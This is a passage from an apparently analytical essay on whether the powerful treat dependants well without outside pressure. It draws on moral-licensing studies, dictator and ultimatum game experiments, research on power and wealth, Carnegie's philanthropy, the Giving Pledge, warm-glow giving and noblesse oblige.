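Still, psychologists spent more than twenty years explaining licensing mainly by self-image, and much of the effect may have depended on having an experimenter in the room. Other behaviour that looks like conscience could also depend on being observed, as it seems to have done for the dictator-game players who paid a dollar to leave the game. A landlord's tenants, for example, may not find out how much his decency depends on his neighbours' scrutiny until that scrutiny ends.

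### Companies and their chief executives

List and Momeni, in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, tested licensing on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They hired workers online to transcribe images. According to the business school Chicago Booth, they paid part of the wages in advance to tempt workers to do nothing or to report readable images as unreadable. In the published version, which covers more than 1,500 workers, 24% more workers shirked when the employer took up social causes. The increase was 20% in an earlier working paper, which covers more than 3,000.

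Since nobody supervised these workers in person, the result fits the self-image route better than most of the laboratory evidence does. But the employer did the good deed, and the workers were cheating someone more powerful than themselves. Some may simply have thought a charitable employer could afford the loss. List acknowledged to the news site Mic that remote workers looking for extra cash may differ from a firm's regular staff. In another field experiment, an employer's good works had the opposite effect, reducing false reporting by workers about as much as an honour code did.

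Evidence about the people in charge bears more directly on the question. *License to Ill* (Ormiston and Wong, 2013) found that firms with a record of socially responsible conduct were more likely to treat people badly later, especially under chief executives who made a public show of their morality. *Moral Licensing at the Top* (2026) builds on the work of Chu and colleagues (2024), who found that companies developing green technology may cut back their other social programmes, particularly after public recognition. Both patterns are strongest where there is an audience, as we would expect if the licence came from reputation.

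Neither finding shows that the good conduct caused the bad, because a company that expects to do something unpopular has a reason to do something popular first. Individuals also seem to plan ahead in this way. In *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012) told participants that they would soon have to do something that might look racist, such as turning down a Black job candidate. The participants then tried to establish beforehand that they were not racist.

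### From students to rulers

We can't use any of these numbers to predict whether a ruler who has founded a hospital will find it easier to seize a village. An effect of 0.5 means a difference of half the typical spread among participants, most of them Westerners, who were filling in a questionnaire or dividing a few dollars. The direction of the effect is a better guide than its size, but even the direction is reasonably well supported only for people who are being observed.

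Rulers usually do have an audience, and they have more control over it than a student has over an experimenter. They can choose a good deed that requires little sacrifice, make sure everyone hears about it, and surround themselves with people inclined to be impressed. That is a reason to expect more licensing among rulers than in the laboratory, though no experiment has tested this. But a ruler who neither needed nor cared about anyone's good opinion would gain nothing from a reputational licence, because disapproval would not restrain him anyway.

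## Are the powerful kinder or harsher to people who cannot push back?

Economists can test how much leverage protects people by comparing two games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. The dictator game is the same except that the second player has to accept the split.

Proposers in ultimatum games offer about 40% of the money on average, and recipients refuse about one offer in six. In dictator games, recipients cannot refuse. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games found an average gift of 28%, with about 36% of dictators giving nothing and 17% splitting the money evenly. If there is $10 to share, the recipient is offered about $4.00 with the power to refuse and given $2.80 without it, so that power is worth roughly $1.20, though the two averages come from different studies of different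 people.

The other $2.80 shows that fear of refusal isn't the only reason people share, but it doesn't show that the other reason is conscience. A dictator may feel sympathy, want to think well of himself, or want to look decent to the experimenter. The experiments with hidden payoffs and paid exits suggest that many dictators who share would rather not have faced the choice. Ultimatum offers are even weaker evidence of conscience. In an experiment designed to separate the motives, people agreed that offering half was right, but this belief had no effect on what they offered. A dislike of unequal outcomes, along with some self-interest, explained the offers better.

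### Weak recipients and powerless ones

Dependants often lose their leverage gradually. Handgraaf and colleagues (2008) studied this in *Less power or powerless?*, using a modified ultimatum game that varied the recipient's power. In the usual form of this game, known as the delta game, a refusal shrinks the money instead of destroying it, multiplying both players' shares by δ, a number between 0 and 1. The table shows what happens if the recipient refuses a split of $8 for the proposer and $2 for the recipient.

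| δ | Proposer loses | Recipient loses | Recipient's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8.00 | $2.00 | Full, as in the ultimatum game |
| 0.5 | $4.00 | $1.00 | Moderate |
| 0.9 | $0.80 | $0.20 | Slight |
| 1 | Nothing | Nothing | None, as in the dictator game |

Proposers who thought only about money would offer less as δ rose and recipients lost power, and they would offer least when δ was 1 and recipients had none. Offers fell as recipients became weaker, but rose again when recipients were powerless. Handgraaf and colleagues found that proposers saw the situation differently when recipients were powerless, and felt socially responsible for them. A proposer facing a weak recipient is probably still bargaining and thinking about how little the other person will accept, while one facing a powerless recipient may think about what a decent person would give.

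The recipients did not expect this. They preferred more power to less and thought it would bring them more money, especially when the alternative was having no power. They were wrong about this game, but their preference would make sense wherever the other side's sense of responsibility might fade.

If the same were true of landlords and rulers, their dependants would be worst off with a little leverage and could gain by losing it. The evidence is mixed. Matarazzo, Pizzini and Greco (2020), in *Influences of a Luck Game on Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, note that many studies directly comparing the two games found higher offers in the ultimatum game, while a few found higher offers in the dictator game. The averages above are also higher for the ultimatum game. Nobody seems to have published a large, direct replication of Handgraaf's experiment.

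Another modified ultimatum game varied how easily recipients could act together, since Emerson had listed collective action as a remedy for weakness. Proposers divided the money more equally when collective action was easy or moderately easy than when it was hard or impossible. Recipients who found it hard to act together also became more willing to accept unequal offers as the game went on, much as Emerson had predicted of the weaker party.

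### When taking is allowed

In a standard dictator game, the dictator can give money to the other player but cannot take any. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, let some dictators take money as well. He gave every student $5 and each dictator another $5, which the dictator could share with an anonymous student in another room. In a final version, both students first earned their money by spending half an hour sorting mail for a charity.

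| What the dictator could do | Number of dictators | Share who gave anything | Average change for the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | +$1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | +$0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, all of it earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The share of dictators who gave money fell by half when they could also take $1. If dictators gave because they cared how much the recipient ended up with, those who wanted to give $2 would still have given $2. List suggests that the option to take changes what it means to give nothing. In the ordinary game, giving nothing is the most selfish choice. When taking is possible, a dictator can give nothing and still see himself as fairly decent, because he could have done worse. The experiment cannot show whether dictators wanted to look decent to themselves or to somebody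 else.

In the three-number model, the chance to take from people gives the powerful an easy excuse for not giving to them. This is bad for people whose masters have great power over them. A landlord who could seize his tenants' cattle may feel generous for leaving the cattle alone, and never ask whether he should lower the rent.

The results were more encouraging in the version with earned money. Two-thirds of those dictators neither gave nor took, and only 28% took anything, although the other students could not stop them. Hume thought that rules of property would not protect creatures too weak to make others feel the effects of their resentment. Most of these dictators followed such rules anyway, but they had learned them in a society that punishes theft.

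Nicholas Bardsley had already found, similarly, that dictators became less willing to give when they could either give up to seven units or take up to two. Zhang and Ortmann (2014), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, re-ran Engel's meta-analysis and confirmed most of it, but found that a chance to take has a significant effect, where Engel had reported none. Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, tried to reduce the effect by making the game less abstract.

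*Taking games* (Flage, 2025) pooled 39 experiments with 7,262 decisions and found that dictators left recipients with more when the money started out as the recipient's and they had to take it than when it started out as their own and they had to give it. Recipients also tended to end up with more when the dictator had to take a larger sum to reach the same final split. People evidently find it harder to take from someone than to withhold a gift. That would help explain why Smith's landlords could end an old custom of low rents without feeling like thieves, since they regarded the land as their own.

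### People who do not know they are being studied

Dictators in a laboratory know that someone set up the choice and will look at the results. In a double-blind procedure, even the experimenter can't tell what each person decided. Dictators tend to give less the better their anonymity is protected. In one double-blind experiment, the dictators had also earned the money by answering quiz questions. Between 92% and 97% of them kept all of it, and nobody gave away more than a fifth. Because they had both earned the money and decided in secret, we can't tell from this result how much secrecy mattered by itself.

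*Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes an experiment in which Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer went further by not telling people that they were in an experiment. At a bus stop in Las Vegas, a man told someone waiting alone that he was late for a ride to the airport, and gave them $20 in casino chips that he had no time to use. A second man, also working for the researchers, stood nearby talking on the phone. In a second version, the first man added that the person could split the chips with the other man however they liked. None of the 60 people in these two versions gave the second man any chips.

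In a third version, the researchers asked people at the same kind of bus stop to take part in a study. While the researcher's back was turned, participants divided real chips between an envelope marked "keep" and one marked "give". They also added fake chips so that nobody could tell the contents by feel. This was the only version in which anyone gave. The researchers conclude in their abstract, reprinted by Decision Science News, that laboratory experiments may substantially exaggerate how generous people are.

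Some readers in a LessWrong discussion of *Are all dictator game results artifacts?* objected that people may simply dislike starting a conversation with a stranger, and that the man had no particular claim to the chips, whereas a recipient in a laboratory has also come to take part. Both objections seem fair. The experiment shows that people do not spontaneously share a windfall with whoever is standing nearby, but not that they care about others only when someone is watching.

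People who do not know they are being studied can behave quite well when something clearly belongs to someone else. In *The Misaddressed Letter Experiment*, Leigh and Leigh (2018) sent misaddressed letters to households, and people returned about half of them. The gender, race or ethnicity suggested by the name on the envelope made no significant difference. Returning a letter brings no reward, and the intended recipient usually never finds out who kept it. But the name on the envelope makes it clear whose letter it is, and people may find that harder to ignore than a stranger's possible interest in some casino chips.

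### What power does to the people who hold it

A dictator in these games is an ordinary student with power over someone for a few minutes. Psychologists have also studied whether power changes how people feel and think. In *Power, distress, and compassion*, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008) had participants tell each other face to face about experiences that had made them suffer. Those who felt more powerful in general felt less distress and less compassion as they listened. They were no worse at recognising the other person's emotions, and the researchers suspected that they were less interested in forming a relationship. People who need nothing from their dependants may likewise have less reason to seek their friendship. But the researchers measured how powerful participants already felt, and people who feel powerful may differ in other ways that affected the results.

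Other experiments tried to make people feel powerful, often by asking them to remember a time when they had power over someone. Galinsky and colleagues reported in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* that people made to feel powerful were more likely to draw an E on their own forehead so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them. In other experiments in the paper, powerful participants more often forgot that others did not know what they themselves knew, and were worse than a control group at identifying emotions.

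Many Labs 3, a large replication project, repeated the forehead experiment and found no effect. That raises doubts about the other experiments that asked people to remember having power, though some of their findings may still be correct.

The study designs also have weaknesses. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 studies and found that 64% compared people with high power to people with low power without a neutral group. A difference between the two groups could mean that power made people less considerate or that powerlessness made them more attentive, but more than half of the studies credited it to high power. Feenstra, Oedzes and colleagues (2022), in *Rival or comrade?*, found that 163 of 279 experiments that manipulated power specified how powerful the participant was but not how powerful the other person was.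 Many of these experiments therefore provide evidence about powerful people's attitudes to others in general, not about how they treat someone who depends on them.

Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) put participants in charge of groups and paid them according to their decisions. Leaders could choose an option that increased their own earnings while reducing the group's total. Those with more followers or more options to choose from did this more often. In a second experiment, which followed leaders over time, those who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but power still corrupted them.

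Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) measured moral identity, meaning how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of who they are. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour among people with a weak moral identity and less among people with a strong one. They attributed this to moral awareness, as power seemed to make people with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a decision and the others less so.

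That result supports the objection that people who care more about being good may also examine their excuses more closely. It seems to conflict with Bendahan's finding about honesty, although scoring as honest on a personality test is different from having a strong moral identity. Neither experiment gave anyone lasting power over people who depended on them.

The sense of responsibility that Handgraaf's proposers felt also seems to depend on where people direct their attention. Scholl, Sassenberg and colleagues (2017), in *A matter of focus*, asked students to write about a happy event in their own life or in someone else's. The students then imagined organising a large sports event and made decisions that would affect the athletes. Those who had written about another person rated their responsibility for the athletes at 7.0 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.4 for those who had written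 about themselves.

In a second experiment, students who had written about another person felt much more responsible when they played a manager than when they played an assistant. Students who had written about themselves showed no clear difference. The effects are modest, and the experiment measured only how responsible students said they felt, not whether they would give anything up. Still, if thinking about someone else for a few minutes can make power feel more like a duty, a landlord who rarely sees or thinks about his tenants may feel little duty towards them.

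### How rich people behave

Rich people are used to having more than others, so experiments on them might tell us more than experiments on students. Paul Piff and colleagues became famous for reporting that rich people behave worse, but later evidence mostly contradicts their findings. In their studies, people of higher social class gave less and cheated more, and drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off pedestrians.

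One proposed explanation for the conflicting studies is that the rich are less generous only where inequality is high. Schmukle and colleagues tested this with large representative samples from the United States, Germany and 30 countries. According to their abstract, reprinted by MindBlog (2019), they found no sign that the rich were less generous, even where inequality was high.

*Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, 2021) reports an experiment on rich and poor people who did not know they were being studied. The researchers put misaddressed envelopes through the doors of 180 rich and 180 poor households in a Dutch city. The rich households had average wealth of about €2.5 million and the poor ones about €27,000. Each envelope was partly see-through and held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson, along with either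 a banknote or a card for the same amount that only the grandson could use.

| Contents | Returned by rich households | Returned by poor households |
|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 77% | 28% |
| Card usable only by the grandson | 86% | 48% |

The difference between the two rows suggests that some poor households kept the banknotes because they needed the money. Poor households also returned fewer envelopes as more weeks passed since payday, while the number rich households returned stayed about the same. When Andreoni and colleagues accounted for this and for the distance to a postbox, the gap for the cards fell from 38 to 31 percentage points. They could not explain the rest, which might be due to education, status or wealth itself. Leigh and Leigh also found that people in richer neighbourhoods returned more letters.

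These results count against the idea that wealth makes people callous, but returning the envelope took only about three minutes, and a rich household had little use for the banknote. Rich people may look less generous when giving takes time instead of money. PsyPost's *People with higher socioeconomic status are more charitable with their money* describes an experiment in which people of higher status were more willing to give money but less willing to give time.

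Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy (2015) tested whether Dutch millionaires treated poor people differently when they could not refuse an offer. *High-status individuals are held to higher ethical standards* describes how each millionaire divided €100 with either another millionaire or someone who earned less than €12,500 a year. The millionaires were more generous to poor recipients who could not refuse than to those who could. They also gave more than participants had in any previous dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse.

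This finding comes closest to confirming Handgraaf's result, and it comes from people who really are rich. It also fits the idea that people bargain rather than give when the recipient can refuse. But €100 is at most 0.01% of a millionaire's wealth, so giving all of it away would be a very small sacrifice. The millionaires were also customers of a bank that had helped organise the study, and they may have wanted to make a good impression. People hold the rich to higher standards, so a millionaire who kept the money might have expected to look worse than a student who did the same.

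### Small sums, short experiments

Larger stakes seem to reduce what people give out of goodwill more than what they offer to someone who can refuse. When researchers raise the sum, people give a slightly smaller share of it in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse, while offers in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can, hardly change. *Hyper altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* reports that the most generous gifts disappear when the sum is large. All of these experiments involve far less than a landlord stands to gain by clearing an estate, and we can't assume that the decline would stay small at those stakes.

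A greater difficulty is that power over someone can last for years. A proposer who feels responsible for a powerless stranger can act on the feeling by giving up a few dollars once, but a landlord faces the same families every year, and the total cost of being kind to them keeps growing. Repeated contact could strengthen his sense of duty, or he could tire of it and find reasons to think the families no longer deserve help. Bendahan's second experiment, which followed leaders over time, gives some reason to worry, but it was much shorter than a tenancy.

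The experiments also compare people who face someone with leverage to others who face someone without it. They do not follow one person who has needed the same workers for years and then stops needing them. Such a person might feel gratitude or loyalty that a student would not feel towards an anonymous partner. He might also discover that he had been kind only because he needed them.

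## What does the giving of the very rich show?

Very rich people decide what to do with sums larger than any experimenter could offer, and most recipients of their gifts can do nothing for them in return. Their giving is therefore evidence of whether the wish to be good still affects what people do when a great deal of money is at stake, though it doesn't show how they treated people while making the money. The steelmaker Andrew Carnegie is a useful case because he explained in print how he thought about both.

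### Carnegie and his steelworkers

In his 1889 essay *The Gospel of Wealth*, Carnegie argued that under competition an employer of thousands has to keep every cost down, including wages, or his firm will fail. The same competition makes a few men who are good at business very rich. Carnegie admitted that this system had made the employer "little better than a myth" to his workers and left neither class with much sympathy for the other. But he thought it made humanity better off and that nobody could escape it, so the only question left was what a rich man should do with his money.

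He considered three ways to dispose of a fortune. Leaving it to one's children usually harms them, he thought. Leaving it to the public at death deserves no thanks, since the dead cannot keep it, and he wanted heavy taxes on large estates to push rich men to act sooner. He favored the third way, giving the money away while alive. A rich man, he argued, should live modestly, provide for his family, and manage the rest as a trustee for "his poorer brethren", because he would do better for them than they could do for themselves.

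Carnegie then compared gifts with wages, using the example of Peter Cooper, an industrialist who had founded an institute in New York that taught working people for free. Carnegie argued that if Cooper had paid out the same money in wages, his workers would have wasted much of it on "the indulgence of appetite", and even the part they spent on their homes would have done less good than the institute did. Carnegie did not put it so bluntly, but his argument implies that workers can gain when their employer keeps wages down and later builds them a library.

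In 1892 Carnegie's company demanded that the skilled men at its mill in Homestead, Pennsylvania, accept lower pay rates, and it set out to break their union. Carnegie, who was in Scotland, had left his partner Henry Clay Frick in charge and backed him by letter. Frick locked the workers out and sent for 300 guards from the Pinkerton detective agency, and at least ten people died in the battle that followed. The state militia occupied the town, the strike collapsed in November, and the company then ran the mill without a union, with lower pay and longer hours for many of the men. In 1898 Carnegie gave the area a library, but men on twelve-hour shifts had little time to read there.

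Carnegie gave away about $350 million over 18 years, some 90% of his fortune, and paid for 2,509 libraries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'The man who dies rich dies disgraced'*). Guilt over the Homestead strike may have influenced some of the gifts, but it can't explain his plan to give everything away, which Milestone Documents' *Andrew Carnegie* dates to his early thirties, more than twenty years before the strike. The plan may have made the wage cuts easier for him to accept, a kind of moral licensing based on good deeds he still intended to do.

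In terms of the three-number model, Carnegie seems to have valued his self-image very highly, since he gave up nine-tenths of his fortune at least partly for its sake. Yet it took him almost no effort to excuse low wages. His excuses were that competition was to blame, that Frick was handling the dispute, and that the money would do more good as a gift. The first is doubtful, because the company's annual profits rose from about $4 million in 1892 to about $40 million in 1900, and it could have shared more of that with its workers. The skilled men had bargained for part of the mill's income before the strike, but afterwards Carnegie decided how much to give them and in what form.

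### How much the richest Americans give

Few rich people have followed Carnegie's rule. Forbes estimated in 2025, in figures republished by Graphic Online, that the 400 richest Americans had given away $319 billion over their lives. That was 4.6% of their wealth, down from 5% the year before. Three-quarters of them had given less than 5%, and 40% had given less than 1%.

The very richest tend to give smaller shares of their wealth. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune* reports a February 2026 Forbes count in which 17 of the 25 biggest donors had given more than 10% of their wealth. Among the 12 richest Americans, only the investor Warren Buffett had done so.

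Forbes tries to count only money that has reached working charities, which leaves out a lot of what donors describe as giving. In *The Giving Pledge at 15*, a report for the left-leaning Institute for Policy Studies, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) looked at 57 rich American individuals and couples who promised in 2010 to give away at least half their wealth. By 2025 these donors had given an estimated $206 billion, of which about $164 billion went to private foundations, mostly ones that they or their families controlled. At least another $5 billion probably went to donor-advised funds. These accounts give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for recommending which charities should get the money.

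American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. The largest ones barely exceed that (Cohn 2026, *Biggest foundations barely donate enough to charity*). The foundations of the living 2010 signers paid out more, with a median of 9.2% in 2023.

It is hard to tell how much of what the very rich give reaches the poorest people, partly because donor-advised funds don't have to name their donors. Rich donors' known preferences aren't encouraging. Collins and colleagues note that these donors favour universities, medical centres, museums and concert halls. At least 24 of the 57 signers gave mostly to institutions they had founded, many of which carry their names. Among Americans in general, only about 6% of donations go to international causes, and only part of that goes to the very poor. The largest exception is the Gates Foundation, which spends heavily on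 health in poor countries.

### A promise nobody can enforce

Those 57 signers had joined the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Buffett launched in 2010. Signers publish a letter promising to give away at least half their wealth, during their lives or in their wills. Lutz (2025), in *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett’s Giving Pledge*, describes it as a moral commitment with no legal force, and the organisers do not track who has given what. Signers who break the promise therefore risk only their reputation and their good opinion of themselves.

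Collins and colleagues checked two groups of American signers.

| Signers | Number | Had given at least half | Average share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in 2010, alive and still billionaires | 32 | 1 couple | 17.8% |
| Died after signing | 22 | 8 | 43% |

The first row makes the signers look worse than they are. They can still keep their word, since the pledge allows them to give at death. The row also includes only people who are still billionaires, so it leaves out seven other founding signers, some of the most generous, who had dropped below a billion dollars largely through their gifts. The headline on Lutz's article, that only 9 of 256 signers had followed through, was even more misleading, because Collins and colleagues had not assessed most of the 256.

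The Giving Pledge told Lutz that the report relied on incomplete data and excluded gifts to foundations. The first complaint is fair, and Collins and colleagues acknowledge that their record is incomplete. The second seems wrong, because their total includes the $164 billion that went to foundations, and the one living couple they credit with keeping the pledge, Laura and John Arnold, gave mostly through a foundation.

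The dead signers in the second row are a better test because they can no longer put off giving, although some of their estates remain unsettled. A little over a third had kept the promise. Their average of 43% is still far above the share the 400 richest Americans have given, but the pledge may not be the reason, since people who already meant to give were probably the most likely to sign. The investor George Soros never signed and has given away 76% of his fortune, according to Forbes estimates cited in Fortune (2026). Buffett, who helped found the pledge, had given 30%.

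Many of the living signers have fallen behind because their fortunes grew faster than they gave. The 32 in the table were worth 283% more in 2025 than in 2010, a growth of about 9% a year even after their gifts. Buffett had promised more than 99% of his wealth. *Legendary Billionaire Investor Warren Buffett Dies at 96* (Verbalaitis, 2026) reported that he had given more than $68 billion when he died on 1 December 2026. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Warren Buffett, billionaire investor of Berkshire Hathaway, dies at 96* (2026) put his fortune at more than $160 billion. If his estate goes to charity as he intended, he will have kept his promise.

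Still, someone who signs a promise to give later can think of himself as generous for decades while he keeps the money, and he can change his mind at any time. Newer pledges have the same weakness. Canelakes (2026) pointed out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the pledge by the founders of the AI company Anthropic to give away 80% of their wealth is revocable.

### When rich people change their minds about what is good

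Carnegie expected public opinion to enforce his rule, and predicted that a man who died with millions he could have given away would die "disgraced". For a few years after 2010, billionaires seemed to be setting themselves a similar rule. More than a hundred signed the Giving Pledge in its first five years, but only a few dozen in the most recent five, according to Shibu (2026), in *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows*. Four signed in 2024 and 14 in 2025.

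The investor Peter Thiel has been trying to speed up the decline. Angelo (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge* that Thiel discourages people from signing and has "gently encouraged" signers to withdraw. He has approached about a dozen signers and says most of those he talked to regretted signing. He also warned Elon Musk that Musk's money would go to left-wing charities chosen by Gates. The venture capitalist Ron Conway, who is close to Gates, denies that the pledge favours liberal causes.

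Some signers had already backed away. The pledge letter of Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, disappeared from the website in 2024 without explanation. In 2025 Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, said he was "amending" his commitment so that he could fund his own research institute and for-profit ventures.

Thiel and his allies also have a different idea of what a good billionaire does. Shibu reports that they think the real way to give back is to build successful businesses. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Musk has gone further and said that the giving of MacKenzie Scott, a novelist and the ex-wife of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, makes the world worse.

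They may be right about some companies. A firm that develops a cheap vaccine could easily do more good than a concert hall. But a billionaire who adopts this standard can meet it by carrying on as before, so we can't tell whether he holds it because it is true or because it is convenient. Carnegie reasoned the same way about wages when he argued that money does more good in the hands of able men than in their workers' hands. Thiel's allies apply the argument to charity as well.

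Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts that a billionaire who keeps his money has less reason to think badly of himself once his friends keep theirs. The new standard also gives him a respectable excuse. He may therefore give far less than he did in 2010, even if he wants to be good just as much. If so, his wish to see himself as good protects the people who depend on his gifts only while his circle agrees that he owes them something.

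The drop in sign-ups doesn't prove that this has happened, because signing is a public act and people can give without it. *US ultra wealthy gave $107bn in 2025 as philanthropy reshapes wealth planning* (Randall, 2026) reports that American ultra-wealthy donors gave 43% more in 2025 than in 2022. Share prices also rose over those years, so donors may not have given a larger part of their wealth. Some of the rich also face pressure to give faster from their younger heirs, according to Fortune (2026). The economist Tyler Cowen welcomed the pledge's decline in *Good Riddance to the 'Giving Pledge'* (2026), dismissing the pledge as a vote for "image over substance". If he is right, recipients may lose little when people stop signing.

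### Warm glow

Carnegie was suspicious of people who give to feel good. He described a writer who gave a beggar a quarter without knowing how the man would spend it, and complained that the writer had "only gratified his own feelings". In 1990 the economist James Andreoni, who later helped run the Dutch experiment with misaddressed envelopes, modelled this motive, which he called "warm glow".

Economists had assumed that a donor cares about two things, *x*, the money he has left for himself, and *G*, the total that everybody gives to the cause. Andreoni added a third, the donor's own gift, *g*, so that his satisfaction is

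U(x, G, g)

Suppose a landlord is about to give £40 towards a village school when a neighbour unexpectedly gives £20. If the landlord cares only about *x* and *G*, he will cut his own gift by most of the £20, because the school now needs him less. If he cares only about *x* and *g*, he will still give £40, and he would give the same if the roof fell in and the school needed twice as much, because his pleasure comes from having given £40.

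Warm glow therefore predicts gifts that respond weakly to what recipients need. Most donors seem to fall between the two extremes, since private gifts to a charity usually fall when the government funds it, but by less than the government's grant. In a 1992 survey, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Nobody had to pay, and most people find it hard to picture 200,000 birds, but the answers seem to reflect how much people value feeling helpful more than how much they value the birds.

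Andreoni left open where the warm glow comes from. It could be pleasure in being praised, relief at having done something about suffering, or a better opinion of oneself, as self-signalling would suggest. A university building named after the donor could supply all three, which may be why rich donors like to fund them.

But some gifts that pass over the neediest have motives other than warm glow. Carnegie passed over them because he believed that people who deserved help seldom needed it. Buffett gave up much of the warm glow when he committed most of his fortune in 2006 to a foundation that carried the Gateses' name. He also required the foundation to spend each year's gift in full by the following year, which makes sense only if he cared about what the money did.

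### Giving in secret

Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune from duty-free shops, gave for more than a decade without public praise. In 1984 he secretly transferred nearly everything he owned to a foundation. It gave money to universities and hospitals on condition that they kept the source quiet, and many never learned who he was. Forbes kept listing him among the richest Americans. The secret came out in 1997, when the sale of the business was about to expose it. Collins and colleagues found that, of the 22 Giving Pledge signers who had died by 2025, only Feeney had given away his entire fortune, about $8 billion, in his lifetime.

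For thirteen years Feeney was close to the position of the just man in Glaucon's test, who has to do without a reputation for justice. He had given away nearly all he had, but people who read about him in a magazine thought he was keeping his fortune. The recipients had no leverage over him, and almost nobody knew about the gifts. Reputation can't explain his giving before 1997, though his lawyers and staff did know about it. He also had other reasons to want privacy, including his family's safety, and sympathy would explain his gifts as well as the wish to see himself as good does.

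We can't say how many others give secretly, as Feeney did, because those who succeed in hiding their gifts leave no record. The rules that hide anonymous donors also hide people who give nothing, so we can't defend billionaires in general by supposing that many of them give in secret.

Scott's giving is less secret than Feeney's but much larger. She gave about $7 billion in 2025, a third of the total from that year's largest American gifts, while staying out of the spotlight (Lake, 2026, *MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for one-third of America's $19.2 billion in megagifts*). But she is still famous for her giving, so it is weaker evidence than Feeney's for a motive beyond reputation. She also remains rich. *The MacKenzie Scott paradox* (Lake, 2026) put her total giving at $26 billion and her remaining wealth at more than $35 billion.

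### What a few per cent can do

Even a small share of a vast fortune can do a great deal of good. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that the best health programmes save a life for a few thousand dollars. At $5,000 a life, one per cent of a $100 billion fortune would save 200,000 people, though the cost per life would rise once the cheapest programmes had all the money they could use. A child who survives malaria benefits just as much if the donor hardly noticed the expense.

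How much donors give up matters a great deal in measuring how strong their wish to be good is. In *My Philanthropic Pledge*, Buffett (2010) wrote that by giving away 99% of his wealth, he and his family "will give up nothing we need or want". He thought that people who put money in a collection plate and went without dinners out gave up more. Tax deductions reduce the cost further, and Collins and colleagues estimate that they could return as much as 74 cents of each dollar to the richest donors.

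If Buffett was right, most of the 400 richest Americans could give away half of their wealth without feeling it, yet 40% of them have given less than 1%. This suggests that the wish to be good often fails to make people give even when they would stay just as comfortable. But they may have other reasons not to give. Founders who give away shares in their companies also give up some control, and people who compete to be among the very richest may not want to lose their place. Some may also sincerely doubt that charity works.

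Critics focus on who controls the money. In *The Myth of the Generous Billionaire*, Fowler (2026) points out that Buffett's estate goes to four foundations run by his children, who have until the end of 2034 to give it away. Fowler adds that a taxable estate of that size could have owed the government $60 billion. The family has in one sense given up the wealth, because the children can't legally spend it on themselves. But the children decide who gets it and when, while voters would have had some say over how the government spent the tax.

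People who rely on a donor have no claim to the next gift. An employee can sue for unpaid wages and a pensioner can vote, but a clinic that loses a grant can only look for another donor. Buffett gave the Gates Foundation billions of dollars a year for almost two decades under what he had called a lifetime pledge. In June 2026, Fortune reported that he was breaking from the pledge as the fallout from Gates's ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein grew. The patients whose treatment the foundation pays for had no say in his decision and no way to appeal it.

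## Did noblesse oblige protect tenants, serfs and slaves?

Many landed aristocracies had a code for how to treat their dependants. *Noblesse oblige*, French for "nobility obliges", is the idea that high birth brings duties as well as privileges. The phrase dates from about 1808, but the code is much older. A good lord lent seed after a failed harvest, let rent go unpaid in hard years, kept old servants on and spoke up for his people in court. In return he received labour, rent and deference, and in some places soldiers or votes.

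Nobody enforced noblesse oblige consistently. Some countries wrote parts of it into law. Prussia's new legal code of 1794, for instance, required lords to support peasants who fell into poverty. Elsewhere a lord answered mainly to his own conscience and to other lords, who often cared more about rank than about how he treated his peasants. In France, for example, a nobleman could lose his tax exemption for keeping a shop but not for letting his peasants go hungry.

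Lords also preferred their favours to remain gifts rather than become rights. In 1707 tenants and officials of the Bishop of Winchester complained that his steward, Heron, had stopped small customary favours, such as five shillings for a jury to drink the bishop's health. Heron replied that people had come to insist on these favours as rights, and then "your Lordship is not thanked for them". The historian E. P. Thompson, in *Customs in Common* (1991), uses the story to illustrate how money was replacing older ties. It also shows a conflict of interest, since giving a favour as a gift does more for the giver's opinion of himself than honouring it as a right, which would protect the tenant better.

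### Tocqueville's two aristocracies

In *Democracy in America*, the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville compared the old landed lords with the factory owners of the 1830s. He thought the division of labour was creating a new aristocracy. A man who spends twenty years making heads for pins becomes quick at it and fit for little else, while his employer learns to run something like an empire.

But the manufacturer and his workman have no lasting tie. The workman needs an employer, but not this particular one, and they meet only in the factory. Owners also gain and lose fortunes too quickly to form a class with shared traditions. The law required a landed lord to relieve his people's distress, or he believed that custom did. The manufacturer, Tocqueville wrote, impoverishes his workers and then "abandons them to be supported by the charity of the public". He called manufacturers one of the harshest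 aristocracies in history, but also one of the least dangerous, because they were confined to industry.

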